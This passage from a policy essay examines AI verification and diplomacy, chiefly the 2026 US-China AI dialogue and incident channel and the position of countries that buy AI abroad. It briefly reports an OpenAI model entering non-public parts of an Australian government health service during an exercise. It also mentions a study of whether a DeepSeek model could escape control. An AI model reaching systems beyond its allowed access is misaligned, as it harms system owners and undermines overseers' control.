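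In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Russia should have replied within 48 hours, but it gave no satisfactory explanation and invaded on 24 February. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying its annual data.

The arrangements did not cause the war, and they may have prevented smaller misunderstandings, though there would be no record of that. They let Ukraine ask a formal question, and other governments could learn something from the lack of an answer. They could not restrain a government that had decided to attack, because measures against accidental war assume that neither side intends to start one.

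Together with the earlier cases, this suggests that the right tool depends on what the governments fear. If they mainly fear a misunderstanding, talks and shared methods can help before any inspection system exists. If one suspects the other of cheating, unchecked statements are nearly worthless, and it would be safer to test the checks jointly before anyone depends on them. Daley's loop is a serious risk when inspections come close to military secrets, but the late 1980s suggest that it is not inevitable.

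### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade and politics. The declaration on nuclear weapons followed later that year. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

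An American AI model did much to bring about the new talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

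Chinese experts attached conditions to AI dialogue with the United States. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises, and warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and test methods if both sides did so equally. She said in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone.

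The talks began on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the summit, during trade negotiations in Manhattan. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. They were very different from the regular specialist meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

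It accepted within the week. During Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, observed that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something the United States would propose.

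On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, the day before the leaders of Pacific economies were due to meet in Shenzhen, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which events would trigger an alert, or what the recipient of one should do. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), argued that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

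An incident in June shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no sign that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If such a model entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would want immediate assurance that no American agency had sent it. An alert through the new channel might help, but an agency carrying out a deliberate attack could send the same message. The alert would be more convincing if it came with sealed logs that a trusted team could examine.

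The Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November produced few details. China's statement had one line about AI, calling for better communication and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) was disappointed by the result, including the unwritten promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

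By early December the dialogue existed and the governments had agreed to create the channel. Neither had announced that it had sent an alert through the channel, exchanged test results, or given the other any chip counts or training logs. Statements of intent are all they are publicly known to have exchanged, though they may have shared more in private.

More information has come from companies. An analysis cited by Thorbecke found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek has hired an outside group to study whether one of its models could escape human control. American officials could read these reports without any treaty.

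Outsiders can also check some of the claims. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American laboratory can download them and run its own tests. Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. Alibaba has now kept its most powerful model closed too, so this unintended form of verification may become less common as models become more dangerous. It never covered the models that companies or armies keep for internal use.

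The year's diplomacy gives little support to any of the three views. The governments have talked, as MacCarthy and Schonander advised, but haven't yet shown that they exchange technical methods. They have run no checks that could reassure a sceptic or set off Daley's loop. A useful next step would be to rehearse the incident channel. Officials could send each other a few invented alerts, time the replies and compare how each side understood the alerts, without revealing anything about a real model.

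### States that buy their AI abroad

Most countries don't train frontier models, but their hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on them. Reliable checks could show these countries that a foreign model had passed its safety tests and that the model they were using was the one tested. They could rarely confirm this on their own. A government buying access over the internet sends questions to a data centre it does not control, and the supplier could replace the model without telling the government.

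A bilateral arrangement may leave out countries that buy AI models. Washington and Beijing have not promised under theirs to warn anyone else, although Australia's experience in June shows that incidents can occur in third countries. Cai argues that AI governance can't become a closed club and must include developing countries. Buyers could ask more specifically for a right to receive any alert about a model used in their territory.

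They also have reason to fear that safety arrangements will increase a supplier's control over them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its models Fable and Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the company responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in July it was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. A foreign hospital that had built its systems on such a model could have lost access overnight without breaking any rule. If a verification agreement let a supplier's government cut off any country it judged non-compliant, that power would look legitimate and be harder to resist.

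Downloadable models reduce this dependence. A buyer can keep a copy that the developer can't take back, and can use its hash to confirm that it is the version independent testers examined. The buyer must then do its own safety work. Users can also remove the developer's built-in protections, so one country's greater independence may create risks for its neighbours.

Intrusive inspections of buyer states would achieve little. A country with 2,000 chips like those in the 40,000-chip example would need about four years to reach the limit on training runs. A chip count and an occasional visit should be enough, unless the country hosts large data centres for foreign companies. Daley expects any real agreement to depend on the countries where chips and cloud services are located, which would put hosts in a stronger position. A host could ask to see the findings, and could refuse to admit inspectors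 unless suppliers agreed to give its hospitals and ministries several months' notice before cutting them off.
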